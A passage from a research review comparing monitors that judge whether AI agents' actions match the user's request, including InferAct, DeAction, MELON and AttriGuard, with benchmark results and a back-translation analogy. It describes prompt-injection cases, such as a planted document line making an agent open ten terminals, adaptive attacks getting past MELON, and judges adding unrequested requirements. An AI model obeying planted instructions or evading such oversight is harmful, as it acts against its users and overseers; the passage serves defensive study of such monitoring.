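- *Token probability* uses the probability that the model assigns to the answer "false".
- *Token entropy* uses how uncertain the model is between "true" and "false".
- *Multi-step evaluation* has the model rate each step, then combines the ratings.

InferAct has a version that answers true or false and a version that gives a probability. The probability version needs a threshold for raising an alert, which Fang and colleagues set using 50 development examples. The results below are for this version unless stated otherwise.

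The main measure was Macro-F1, the average of the detector's F1 score for identifying failed runs and its F1 score for identifying successful runs. A detector that flagged runs at random, at the agent's failure rate, would score about 0.5.

### How well InferAct did

InferAct had the best Macro-F1 in 11 of 12 combinations of task and model. Its average across the three larger models was 0.655, compared with 0.576 for multi-step evaluation, the best alternative on average. InferAct's lead over the best alternative in each combination was usually smaller, at 2 to 7 points in ten of the twelve and 13 points in one.

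The gap between InferAct and a direct prompt is often larger. With GPT-4-Turbo on WebShop, InferAct scored 0.570 and the direct prompt 0.400. The 0.400 may be a mistake, because the error counts that Fang and colleagues report for the same test imply a score of about 0.53. With Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, InferAct scored 0.619 and the direct prompt 0.289, and both scores are consistent with the error counts.

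In ALFWorld with GPT-4-Turbo, InferAct scored 0.719, below token probability's 0.749. The published scores imply that token probability caught 14 of the 18 failures and raised 14 false alarms, while InferAct caught 15 and raised 19. With only 18 failures in the test, a few runs can determine which method scores higher.

The same calculation shows how much InferAct's verdicts were worth with GPT-4-Turbo:

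| Task | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Flagged runs that failed | Passed runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 142 of 182 (78%) | 58 of 90 (64%) | 71% | 56% |
| HotPotQA | 25 of 68 (37%) | 14 of 172 (8%) | 64% | 21% |
| ALFWorld | 15 of 18 (83%) | 19 of 87 (22%) | 44% | 4% |

In WebShop, a flag was weak evidence that a purchase was wrong. About 67% of all purchases were wrong, compared with 71% of flagged ones. A flag multiplied the odds of failure by 1.2, compared with 3.5 for the invented invoice checker. If only 5% of purchases had been wrong, a flag would have raised the chance that a purchase was wrong to 6%. Llama-3-70B did slightly better, but it flagged 53 of the 90 correct purchases.

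The results in ALFWorld were much better. The odds of failure were 3.8 times as high when GPT-4-Turbo flagged a run, and nearly 10 times as high when Llama-3-70B did. Llama-3-70B flagged 14 of the 18 failures and raised only 7 false alarms. If 5% of runs failed, about a third of its flags would be right, which would be good enough for deciding which runs a person should look at.

ALFWorld also provides the best evidence that writing down T′ helps. The token probability prompt there contains almost the same question as InferAct's comparer, but no reconstructed task. With Llama-3-70B, token probability flagged nothing, so adding the reconstruction raised failures caught from 0 to 14. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, adding it reduced false alarms from 9 to 4 and failures caught from 11 to 10. With GPT-4-Turbo, it made the check slightly worse. The reconstruction seems to help some models a lot and others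 not at all, though these numbers are small.

### What the labels measure

The tests measured whether the agent succeeded, not whether it disobeyed. In WebShop, Yao and colleagues score each purchase with this formula:

score = type × (attributes matched + options matched + price) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

"Price" is 1 if the product is within the budget and 0 otherwise, and "type" is lower if the agent bought an obviously different kind of product. Only a score of 1 counts as success. Suppose a user asks for two attributes, one size and a maximum price. An agent that gets only the size wrong scores 0.75, so the run counts as a failure.

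Human experts, who were presumably trying to buy the right product, succeeded on only 59.6% of WebShop tasks by this standard, although their average score was 82 out of 100. The score also depends on hidden attribute labels, which Yao and colleagues extracted from product descriptions and cleaned up by hand, so a suitable product can lose points because it lacks a label.

HotPotQA is even less like a test of obedience, because an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference. An agent that researches the right question but reaches the wrong answer has failed, yet an accurate reconstructor would still recover the right question. T′ would then agree with T*, and InferAct would pass the run. This probably explains much of why InferAct caught only 37% of the failures on HotPotQA.

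InferAct is better suited to cases in which the agent answers a different question from the one it was given. In one case, the agent was asked how many personnel were in the navy that had Gilliam-class attack transport ships, and it overlooked the detail about the ships. The reconstructor in the earlier version of InferAct inferred a question about the size of "the Navy" in general, which revealed the omission.

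Under Ning and colleagues' definition, many of these failed runs would count as aligned, because the agent tried to do what the user asked. The 78% and 37% in the table are therefore not estimates of how much disobedience InferAct would catch. An agent that follows an injected instruction might be easier to catch than one that buys the wrong size of shade, since its actions would fit the request less well, but an agent trying to hide what it was doing might be harder to catch. Fang and colleagues studied harmless requests that the agent carried out badly, and excluded prompt injection. Ning and colleagues later tested InferAct on computer-use agents, including some that had followed injected instructions.

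Fang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with actions closer to those that worry overseers. They used 30 tasks involving dangerous computer commands or requests to delete, transfer or withdraw something, all taken from R-Judge, a collection of risky situations for agents. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, carried out the tasks. InferAct made 9 errors, multi-step evaluation 15 and the direct prompt 19. Thirty tasks are too few to estimate a false alarm rate with confidence, but the ranking is the same as in most of the larger tests.

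### Where the false alarms came from

Some false alarms came from a model adding requirements of its own. In one ALFWorld task, the agent heated an apple and put it in the fridge, as instructed, but GPT-4-Turbo flagged that the apple might have needed slicing first. When another agent heated a cup in the microwave, GPT-4-Turbo flagged that the cup might contain a drink that needed checking.

Fang and colleagues suggest that such concerns could be useful in real life, and a user might want to know if a cup is full before an agent heats it. But the flag doesn't mean the agent departed from the user's request. An overseer could have the comparer report these concerns separately, so that a flag still means disagreement with the request.

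In WebShop, missing details may be a more common cause. The reconstructed instruction for the shades left out "easy to install", which the user had asked for. If the agent had bought a suitable shade in the right size, a strict comparer could still have flagged the purchase because of that omission. Cohen and colleagues' reconstructors also often lost details.

Fang and colleagues read 100 of the instructions that InferAct inferred in WebShop and found only two ambiguous. This suggests that the inferred instructions were generally clear, but it doesn't show that they were complete.

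InferAct also flags a run if a model's output doesn't follow the required format. With Llama-3-70B this happened in less than 2% of cases, so it explains few of the false alarms.

### Changing the models and prompts

The overseer can use one model to infer the instruction and another to compare it with the actual one. Fang and colleagues tried all nine combinations of GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3-70B, using the version of InferAct that answers true or false.

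The best mixed pair beat the best single model only on HotPotQA. GPT-3.5-Turbo as the reconstructor and GPT-4-Turbo as the comparer scored 0.662 there, against 0.649 when GPT-4-Turbo did both. The gain is small, but the mixed pair is also cheaper. On the other two tasks, using Llama-3-70B for both roles worked best.

The choice of comparer often mattered more than the choice of reconstructor. When GPT-4-Turbo did both jobs in ALFWorld, the score was 0.644. Switching the reconstructor to Llama-3-70B raised the score to 0.747, while switching the comparer raised it to 0.806. On HotPotQA, every pair with GPT-4-Turbo as the comparer scored about 0.65, whichever model wrote T′, since the comparer can read the whole trajectory and work around a poor reconstruction.

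Fang and colleagues tested InferAct with four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and neither its scores nor those of the direct prompt rose consistently with size. The researchers still expect InferAct to improve as models get better at working out intentions. That is plausible, because all the models in these tests are now well behind the frontier, but the results don't show that a more capable model is automatically a better checker. Greater knowledge of the world can also lead to false alarms, such as GPT-4-Turbo's about apples and cups.

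The wording of the reconstructor's prompt made little difference. The original prompt includes a statement that the model has a powerful ability to infer intentions. Removing that statement and rewording the rest changed Llama-3-70B's Macro-F1 by about two points at most.

Fang and colleagues also tried showing a model the request and having it state the intention behind each step before rating that step. This did no better than ordinary multi-step evaluation. The result fits the idea that the reconstructor benefits from not knowing the request, but doesn't test it directly, because InferAct also differs in summarising the whole run as one instruction instead of rating each step.

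### Confidence and cost

If InferAct's probabilities are reliable, an overseer can use them to decide which flags to look at first. To test their reliability, Fang and colleagues measured *calibration error*, roughly the average gap between the probability a detector gives and how often it is right. The error, averaged over the three tasks and three larger models, was 0.23 for InferAct and 0.31 for both token probability and multi-step evaluation.

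A typical error of 23 percentage points is still large, and InferAct did worse with GPT-4-Turbo. Its error in WebShop was 39 percentage points, and token probability was better calibrated on all three tasks. With Llama-3-70B, the best threshold varied from 0.49 in HotPotQA to 0.60 in ALFWorld and 0.98 in WebShop. Using InferAct for a new task would therefore require either labelled runs of that task to set the threshold, or the true-or-false version, whose average Macro-F1 was slightly lower, at 0.624.

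Each InferAct check in WebShop took 4.1 seconds and cost 1.2 cents with GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 1.2 seconds and 0.3 cents for the direct prompt. Multi-step evaluation and self-consistency cost slightly more than InferAct. Since InferAct runs only before critical actions, its cost is unlikely to matter much for purchases. It would matter more if an overseer wanted to check every action in a long run.

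### Using the flags to correct the agent

Fang and colleagues also tested whether InferAct's flags helped the agent do better. GPT-4-Turbo, given the correct answers, played the user. When a detector flagged a run, the simulated user reviewed it and gave feedback, and the agent tried again, for up to three rounds. The simulated user could review only 40% to 45% of the tasks in each round, and false alarms counted against this limit first.

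The table gives the agent's success rate when the feedback explained what had gone wrong:

| Task | Before feedback | InferAct | Best other detector | User checks every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 30.0% | 47.7% | 42.7% | 57.0% |
| HotPotQA | 57.3% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 80.6% |
| ALFWorld | 64.9% | 85.1% | 81.3% | 87.3% |

Fang and colleagues emphasise that InferAct halves oversight work while lowering success by only about 3 percentage points. The 3-point figure comes from a different version of the test, in which the user said only whether the run was right or wrong. Such feedback didn't help the agent much even when the user checked every run, so checking fewer runs could reduce success only slightly. When the user gave explanations, the average loss was 7 points. In ALFWorld it was only 2, so checking fewer than half the runs gave nearly the full benefit.

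In a smaller study, three people gave the feedback on 100 WebShop tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 33% to 48.3% with the probability version of InferAct and 50.3% with the true-or-false version. It reached 47% with token entropy, but only 34.3% with the direct prompt. Token entropy, a simpler uncertainty measure, therefore helped about as much as reconstruction, even though InferAct was clearly better at detecting failures.

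### Later systems

InferAct's first version handled ambiguous behaviour differently. The reconstructor wrote several likely instructions, and the comparer received these and the real one and gave each a probability of matching the actions. The real request therefore only had to be plausible, even if it didn't match the single best guess. For the shades, the comparer gave the real request a probability of zero. The published version uses only one reconstructed instruction.

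Some later defences against prompt injection compare an agent's actions with expected actions instead of reconstructing an instruction from them. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares them with the actions of a second "shadow" agent. A judge must allow any action that resembles one of the shadow agent's, and may allow others that are clearly sensible steps towards the request. Comparing actions avoids having to guess their purpose, but if both agents misread "archive" as "delete", the judge must allow the deletion.

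*ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict which tools it might plausibly use next. Before the next action runs, the system compares the tool the agent chose with that prediction. The agent predicts only the tools' names, because the details depend on what it finds in the meantime. In the invoice example, an unexpected call to a deletion tool would stand out, but the names alone wouldn't show that the agent was moving the wrong year's invoices. A reconstructed instruction probably would.

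*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a direct judge for its final review of high-risk actions. The judge receives the user's request, the proposed action, and the source of each value in that action, with an excerpt. If a line in an invoice told the agent to erase the folder, the judge could see that line, which a reconstructed instruction would leave out.

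## Does it work better than asking directly whether an action fits the request?

Reconstructing the instruction has not worked better than asking directly in the tests so far. Ning and colleagues compared InferAct, which uses reconstruction, with two direct judges on agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. InferAct caught many misaligned actions, but it also flagged so many aligned ones that a flag was weak evidence of misalignment. The comparison put InferAct at a disadvantage in several ways, so it is better evidence about reconstruction at every step than about reconstruction before a purchase or a deletion.

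### The benchmark

Ning and colleagues' benchmark, MisActBench, has 558 recorded runs, in which annotators labelled 1,264 steps as aligned and 1,000 as misaligned. In 562 of the misaligned steps, the agent was following instructions that an attacker had planted on the screen. In 210, it did something harmful through its own mistake. The other 228 were harmless but unrelated to the task, such as opening an irrelevant program.

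The attacked runs came from four existing collections of attacks, and the researchers kept only runs in which the attack succeeded. Harmful mistakes without an attacker were much harder to find. The recordings contained 158 misaligned actions that no attack had caused, and only about a sixth of those were harmful.

The researchers therefore made more cases by having a model choose a plausible mistake for a given task, having an agent carry it out, and inserting the resulting actions into a normal run. In one example, the user asks for a video's subtitles as a separate file, and the agent extracts them and then deletes the video, as if tidying up. These invented cases were only slightly easier to detect. The researchers' own detector caught 72.5% of the unprovoked misaligned actions in runs with an inserted mistake and 66.5% of those in the other runs.

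For each step, a check receives the request, the history, the current screenshot and the proposed action. It has to decide before the action runs.

### Two direct judges

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, proposed a check that breaks the user's request into separate instructions. It does the same with what the agent proposes to do. A model then scores how much each proposed instruction *e* contributes to each of the user's instructions *t*, from 0 for no contribution to 1 for a direct one. The check adds up the scores:

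S(e) = Σ s(e, t)

It flags the proposal only if the total is zero, so an indirect but useful step should pass. For example, looking up a contact's address contributes to "email the summary to Alice", but sending her an unrelated link does not.

Task Shield did well in its inventors' tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. Under the strongest attack, it cut the attackers' success rate against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of user tasks the agent completed from 50.1% to 69.8%.

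Ning and colleagues built the other direct judge, DeAction. It begins with a quick question: is this action obviously a step towards what the user wants? If so, the action goes ahead. If not, a model works through four parts of a longer analysis:

1. Does the screen contain planted instructions?
2. What does the action do? A click is recorded only as a pair of coordinates, so the model has to work out which button is there.
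3. What will happen if the action runs?
4. Given all this, does the action fit the request?

If DeAction flags the action, it sends this analysis back to the agent, which can propose something else.

### How the three checks did

The table shows the results with four models, with false alarm rates calculated from the published precision and recall. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, InferAct flagged 960 of the 1,000 misaligned steps. Those were 48.4% of its flags, so it must have raised about 1,980 flags, including about 1,020 on the 1,264 aligned steps.

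| Model | Check | Misaligned steps flagged (recall) | Aligned steps flagged (calculated) | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | InferAct | 96.0% | 81% | 48.4% |
| | Task Shield | 75.8% | 41% | 59.5% |
| | DeAction | 74.0% | 8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | InferAct | 70.1% | 44% | 56.0% |
| | Task Shield | 73.6% | 37% | 61.3% |
| | DeAction | 76.8% | 7% | 89.9% |
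| GPT-5.1 Instant | InferAct | 87.3% | 65% | 51.4% |
| | Task Shield | 88.8% | 66% | 51.4% |
| | DeAction | 86.4% | 25% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | InferAct | 89.0% | 79% | 47.1% |
| | Task Shield | 69.0% | 53% | 50.6% |
| | DeAction | 63.3% | 12% | 80.1% |

InferAct's F1 scores, between 62 and 65 out of 100, are only slightly higher than the 61 that a useless check would get by flagging every step. That check would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 44%, the share of steps that are misaligned.

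F1 can also rank the models in the wrong order. InferAct had a higher F1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (64.3) than with GPT-5.1 Thinking (62.3), but its flags were less informative with Claude. A flag multiplied the odds that a step was misaligned by 1.2 with Claude and by 1.6 with GPT-5.1 Thinking. DeAction's flags multiplied those odds by about 9 and 11, respectively.

When both methods used Claude, however, a pass from InferAct was slightly better evidence that a step was aligned than a pass from DeAction. InferAct's pass reduced the odds of misalignment to about 0.21 times their previous value, compared with 0.28 for DeAction's. But InferAct passed only about 12% of the steps, so an overseer would still have to check the other 88%.

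In real use, most steps are aligned. Suppose 10 of 1,000 steps are misaligned and the rates for GPT-5.1 Thinking still hold. InferAct would flag 7 of the 10, along with about 430 aligned steps, so about 1.6% of its flags would be right. DeAction would flag about 8 of the 10, along with 68 aligned steps, so about 10% of its flags would be right. In a run of 15 aligned steps, InferAct would raise six or seven false alarms on average, and DeAction would raise one.

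### Was the test fair to InferAct?

InferAct is designed to run just before a few critical actions, such as a purchase, but Ning and colleagues also ran it on ordinary steps. At least three quarters of the labelled steps were not the last in their run, so the reconstructor usually worked from an unfinished task. The verdict then depended on whether the comparer counted T′ as progress.

The people who adapted InferAct for the benchmark also invented a competing method. They changed InferAct's description of the setting and added screenshots. Those changes were necessary, but researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than someone else's.

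DeAction also had an advantage because its prompt included rules similar to those the annotators used. The prompt lists kinds of action that don't count as misaligned, such as clicking on a blank area or trying to recover from an error, and the annotators' guidelines contain much the same list in similar words. Both also classify interacting with a pop-up advert as a departure from the task. A check without these rules could disagree with the labels even if its reasoning was good.

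These points explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The researchers tried DeAction's quick question on its own, a direct question with a single sentence of explanation, using GPT-5.1 Thinking on a random quarter of the benchmark. It caught 86.7% of the misaligned steps with a precision of 70.6%, which implies it flagged about 27% of the aligned ones. InferAct, which uses reconstruction, caught fewer misaligned steps with the same model on the full benchmark and flagged more of the aligned ones (44%).

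A fairer test would run InferAct only before actions that are hard to undo, and give its comparer the annotators' rules. It should also include a version whose comparer is given only T′ and T*, since the usual comparer also gets the trajectory.

### Does DeAction's lead hold on someone else's test?

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested DeAction and three plainly prompted models on 324 actions by computer-use agents, all involving harmless user requests. The judges had to label each action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe, without seeing the earlier steps. DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 58% accurate, compared with 84% on MisActBench, and labelled only 21% of the unsafe actions as unsafe.

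That looks like a collapse, but a guardrail blocks unrelated actions as well as unsafe ones. The published figures allow a rough calculation of how often each judge would have blocked an action for either reason:

| Judge | Unrelated or unsafe actions blocked | Allowed actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 90% | 4% |
| DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 30% |
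| GPT-5.1 | 77% | 15% |

DeAction did about as well by this measure as on MisActBench, where it caught 74% of misaligned steps and flagged 8% of aligned ones. Its main weakness was telling unsafe actions from irrelevant ones, which still matters to an overseer who treats irrelevant actions as a minor problem. The table also shows that DeAction's questions cut Claude's false alarms by about two thirds, though plain Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than both DeAction and Claude alone.

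*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) also found that specific questions help. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends him $30 instead. The paper's judge checks whether the chosen tool suits the task, whether each value can be traced to the request or an earlier result, and whether the request could be read another way. On a benchmark of office tasks, averaged over 11 models, a plain judge was wrong about 32.4% of the misaligned runs and interfered with 31.2% of the successful ones. For the judge with specific questions, these rates were 18.7% and 13.0%.

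Asking whether a request has another reading catches ambiguity that reconstruction can miss. If a user says only "handle my payment requests" and the agent pays the overdue ones, T′ will be something like "pay the overdue requests". A comparer could reasonably decide that this covers "handle". But She and colleagues would count the payment as misaligned because the agent should have asked what the user wanted.

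### What happened in live tests

A check that runs alongside an agent can also help it recover. Ning and colleagues tested this with an open agent, OpenCUA-72B, on 50 tasks in which attackers had planted instructions, chosen because attacks had worked especially well on them before. GPT-5.1 Instant ran the checks, and the agent could revise a flagged action up to three times. The researchers also measured success on tasks with no attacker.

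| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 48% | 39.0% |
| Task Shield | 22% | 58% | 36.6% |
| InferAct | 22% | 70% | 36.5% |
| DeAction | 2% | 60% | 39.6% |
| DeAction with cheaper models for some steps | 8% | 68% | 40.6% |

Attackers succeeded in 16 runs without a defence, 11 with InferAct and one with DeAction. InferAct's five-run improvement could be partly luck, but the difference between InferAct and DeAction is much harder to explain by luck.

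InferAct stopped surprisingly few attacks, given that it had flagged 87% of misaligned steps with the same model on the benchmark. One possible reason is the feedback. DeAction's feedback can identify a particular sentence on the page as a planted instruction. InferAct was designed to get its feedback from a person or from known answers, but the researchers had a model write it for these tests. An agent that receives objections to most of its actions may also have trouble telling which objections matter, although the tests didn't examine this.

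InferAct had the highest rate of task success under attack, with 35 of 50 runs compared with DeAction's 30. The cheaper version of DeAction had 34, so InferAct's lead may not mean much. Task success also doesn't show that the agent did only what the user asked. Without a defence, OpenAI's computer-use agent completed 82% of its users' tasks, while attackers succeeded in 42% of the runs, so in at least 24% of runs the agent did what both the user and the attacker wanted.

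Even DeAction flagged 16% of steps in ordinary tasks with no attack, averaged over three agents, or two to three steps in a run of 15. Many of these were presumably false alarms. In about three quarters of cases, the agent found within two attempts an action that DeAction accepted. With DeAction, two agents completed more ordinary tasks, and the third's completion rate fell by about two points. The figures without a defence came from a public leaderboard, so small differences may have other causes. A check that raises false alarms can therefore still be usable if a flag only makes the agent reconsider.

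Direct judging helped much less when agents did the right task carelessly. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took tasks their agent could already complete and added something to the computer that the agent should leave alone. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also holds other history that should stay. Without a guardrail, the agent completed all 45 tasks but did damage in 17 of them. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview checking each action as the guardrail, it did damage in 15. The guardrail corrected one damaging run and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had gone well without it.

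InferAct might well have missed the same mistakes. An agent that wipes the whole browser history has also cleared the YouTube history, so the run would pass under one-way coverage. There appear to be no published results for reconstruction on these tasks.

### What the judge needs to see

Ning and colleagues tested how much history DeAction needs. It did better with short step descriptions than with screenshots, and worst with a list of past actions alone. This is useful for reconstruction too, because an action like "Click at 339, 76" could mean almost anything without the screen.

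Even when given the screen, DeAction sometimes misread a click. In a presentation program, an agent opened the "Slide" menu to look for a way to make a summary slide. DeAction misidentified the menu as "Window" and flagged the click. A reconstructor that made this mistake would include it in T′, and the comparer might be unable to detect it.

In another case, DeAction made a mistake despite reading everything correctly. The user had asked the agent to download a dataset by following a document. An attacker had added a line to the document saying that the download required ten open terminals (windows for typing commands). DeAction treated this line as part of the instructions, and the agent opened the extra terminals. Seeing the request didn't help because the user had asked the agent to follow the document.

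A judge can guard against this by keeping a separate record of what the user authorised. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) trained small models to do this on a phone, so that private screens never leave the device. At each step, the model updates three lists: what the user has authorised, what has appeared on the screen without the user's authority, and what the agent has finished. In the paper's example, the agent looks up a friend's number in a chat and later prepares a payment to someone else. By then, the chat is too far back for the model to see, but the number is still on one of its lists.

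The test used 210 runs containing violations, each paired with a harmless run in which the user had authorised the same operations. The best small model blocked 76.2% of the violations and interrupted 15.7% of the harmless runs. Before training, it had blocked 64.5% and interrupted 75.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger model that runs in the cloud, blocked 95.5% and interrupted 7.6%.

The record accounted for much of the improvement. In a separate comparison, a model with the full record blocked 82.8% of violations. Replacing the lists of authorised and unauthorised things with a free-form summary reduced this to 77.6%, and removing the lists reduced it to 73.1%. The researchers also picked 35 pairs of identical actions, with one action in each pair authorised and the other not. The model judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs with the full record, but in only 7 without the lists.

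Those pairs are a problem for any check that relies on T′ alone. "Send $50 to this number" accurately reconstructs both the authorised payment and the unauthorised one. If the user's request was "pay Sam back", the comparer needs information about whose number it is.

The small model also helped in live use on 110 phone tasks with planted attacks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and the agent completed 58 tasks instead of 48. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the benchmark counts an attack stopped halfway as partly successful.

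### Rerunning the agent instead

Another way to check whether an agent is obeying its user is to change what it reads and see whether it still does the same thing. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides the user's request from the agent to test whether it would have acted the same way without it. Reconstruction instead hides the request from an observer, who tries to work out what the agent was told to do.

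Write A for the agent's next action, H for its earlier actions and O for the text its tools have returned. If a planted instruction has taken over, then

P(A | T*, H, O) ≈ P(A | O)

The request and the agent's earlier actions no longer have much effect on what it does next, though they have a large effect in a normal run.

To test this, MELON runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but a neutral prompt to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the original agent then tries to make a tool call similar to one from the second run, MELON stops it. In the invoice example, an agent that reads "erase this folder" in a file will try to erase the folder in both runs, but it will move the invoices only in the original run, where it was asked to archive them.

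MELON also saves every tool call from the second run, because the original agent may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's. It compares only the tool calls, since the surrounding text can differ even when both runs do the same thing. Comparing the text as well raised the success rate of one attack from 1% to 17%.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average success rate of four attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 68% of its ordinary tasks, down from 80%. MELON raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from somewhere else, such as a to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, and they may be, but the agent was doing what its user had asked.

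*AttriGuard* takes the opposite approach, keeping the request and weakening the outside text. Before its shadow agent acts, a model rewrites the tool outputs. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into descriptions, so an order to email a file becomes a statement that the page contains an instruction to email it. A stronger setting also removes claims that an action is necessary. The shadow agent should then still take actions that the user's request supports, but not those that depended on a planted command.

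In tests on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, none of four standard attacks got past AttriGuard. With AttriGuard in place, the Gemini agent completed 67% of its ordinary tasks, up from 58%, and the Llama agent completed 54%, down from 60%. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker version that rewrote only the code-like structures let through 12% of attacks of one kind, while the standard version stopped all attacks of that kind.

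Attackers who knew how the defences worked did better. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. It succeeded on 4 tasks against AttriGuard and 50 against MELON. MELON had stopped nearly all the standard attacks on the same model, so a low success rate for standard attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. Nobody seems to have tested a reconstruction check in this way.

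MELON's results also varied depending on who tested it. With Llama 3.3 70B, its inventors found that it cut the attack success rate from 28.5% to 1.3%. In AttriGuard's tests, which used the same benchmark but a partly different set of attacks, it cut the rate only from 15.5% to 10.5%. InferAct's poor results on MisActBench also come from a competitor, so an independent test would be useful.

MELON reruns the agent with the user's request hidden, so it can only catch actions that outside text has caused. If the agent deletes the invoices because it misread "archive", it won't delete them in the rerun, and MELON will let the deletion through. An accurate reconstruction of the instruction would expose that mistake.

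It also depends on the attacker needing the agent to use a tool. In a review of 66 attacks that got past MELON, 73% had worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. AttriGuard doesn't try to stop such attacks. It also excludes tasks in which the user lets outside text decide everything, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". Reconstruction can fail on these tasks too, because "pay the electricity bill" doesn't match "complete my to-do list" unless the comparer has the list.

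MELON and AttriGuard both need a second run of the agent. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, while AttriGuard took 32 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds without a defence. An overseer who has only a record of a finished run can't use either method, but could still reconstruct the instruction or ask a judge directly whether the actions fit the request.

### A monitor in use

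Developers have also built direct judging into their products, as in Anthropic's automated check for its coding agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes another check, which judges whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. Unlike Anthropic's check, it reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

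OpenAI treats a flag as a reason to investigate. It tells developers that a flag "does not establish" that the agent acted against its instructions. OpenAI also advises them to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions, because the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. When the monitor stops a conversation, the developer is supposed to have someone compare the agent's actions with the intended work.

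The monitor runs alongside the agent, which doesn't wait for a verdict before each action. The agent could therefore delete the invoices before the monitor stops it.

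## When does back-translation hide errors or report false ones?

In back-translation, one translator translates a text, such as a questionnaire, into another language, and a second, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. Someone then compares the back-translation with the original and treats any difference as a sign of a mistake. *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool* (Tyupa, 2011) cites a survey in which 38 of 47 nursing studies about translating questionnaires and similar instruments used back-translation.

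In this analogy, the original text corresponds to the request, the translation to the trajectory, and the back-translation to the reconstructed instruction. A bilingual reader can examine the translation directly, so researchers can find out how often back-translation gives the wrong result.

In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), Brislin had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam translate or back-translate essays in ten languages. The six essays covered three subjects at two levels of difficulty. Translation quality depended on the language, subject and difficulty, and some subjects caused more trouble in some languages than in others. Brislin tried five criteria for whether two versions were equivalent. Some compared meanings, and others predicted whether people would respond to both versions in the same way. He concluded that studying people's responses to both versions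 can show that a translation works like the original.

### Four ways to get one sentence wrong

Suppose a translator has to put "The bank is closed" into German, and the bank is the kind that holds money. The correct translation is "Die Bank ist geschlossen". These invented examples show how the round trip can mislead:

| What goes wrong | German version | Back in English | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
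| Copying | Die Bank ist closed | The bank is closed | Hidden error |
| Repair | Die Bank ist geschossen | The bank is closed | Hidden error |
| Cancelling errors | Das Ufer ist geschlossen | The bank is closed | Hidden error |
| Backward error | Die Bank ist geschlossen | The bench is closed | False alarm |

In the first row, the translator didn't know the German for "closed" and left it in English. A German reader may not understand the sentence, but the back-translation still contains "closed".

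In the second, a missing letter has turned "closed" into "shot". The back-translator sees that a bank can't be shot, guesses the intended meaning and writes that.

In the third, the translator has chosen the German word for the side of a river. The back-translator correctly translates that word as "bank", which hides the mistake. Because "bank" has two meanings in English, the comparer can't tell which one the German sentence has.

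The German in the last row is correct. But "Bank" can also mean a bench, and the back-translator picked the wrong meaning.

A more skilled back-translator would cause fewer false alarms like the last one but would probably hide more errors like the second by repairing them.

Real translations often combine these problems. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, put "tit for tat" into Portuguese with Babelfish, a free online translator of the time. Babelfish translated "tit" as the name of the bird and left "tat" in English, giving "melharuco para o tat". It then translated this nonsense back into English as "tit for tat".

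The same program translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian, and Somers considered the result quite acceptable apart from a possible gender error. The back-translation began "Selections this connection in order to watch", so anyone who saw only the English would have thought the Italian was bad.

One of Somers's Russian examples contains both a false alarm and a real mistake. "Once, a jolly swagman camped beside a billabong" came back as "the cheerful tramp has broken camp about a mouth of the river". A comparer would have good reason to flag both the broken camp and the river mouth, but only the river mouth is a mistake in the Russian. To break camp in English is to pack up and leave, the opposite of the original. But the Russian phrase, which literally means "broke camp", is the normal way to say that someone pitched one. The river mouth was in the Russian translation,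 but a billabong is a waterhole.

### Back-translation of questionnaires

The best evidence on human translators comes from surveys that ask the same questions in many countries. In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Behr examined the back-translation records of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. She had other people compare the original questions with the back-translations again, and they didn't consistently find the same supposed flaws as the official reviewers. She also had native speakers check the translations directly, which showed that back-translation had found some real problems but had raised quite a few false alarms and, more importantly in Behr's view, missed many problems.

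Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example of each outcome from that study:

- One question mentioned charities and gave "fundraising, campaigning" as examples of what they do. The back-translation said "election campaigning", because the German version had used *Wahlkampf*, which refers only to elections. This was a real mistake, and the check caught it.
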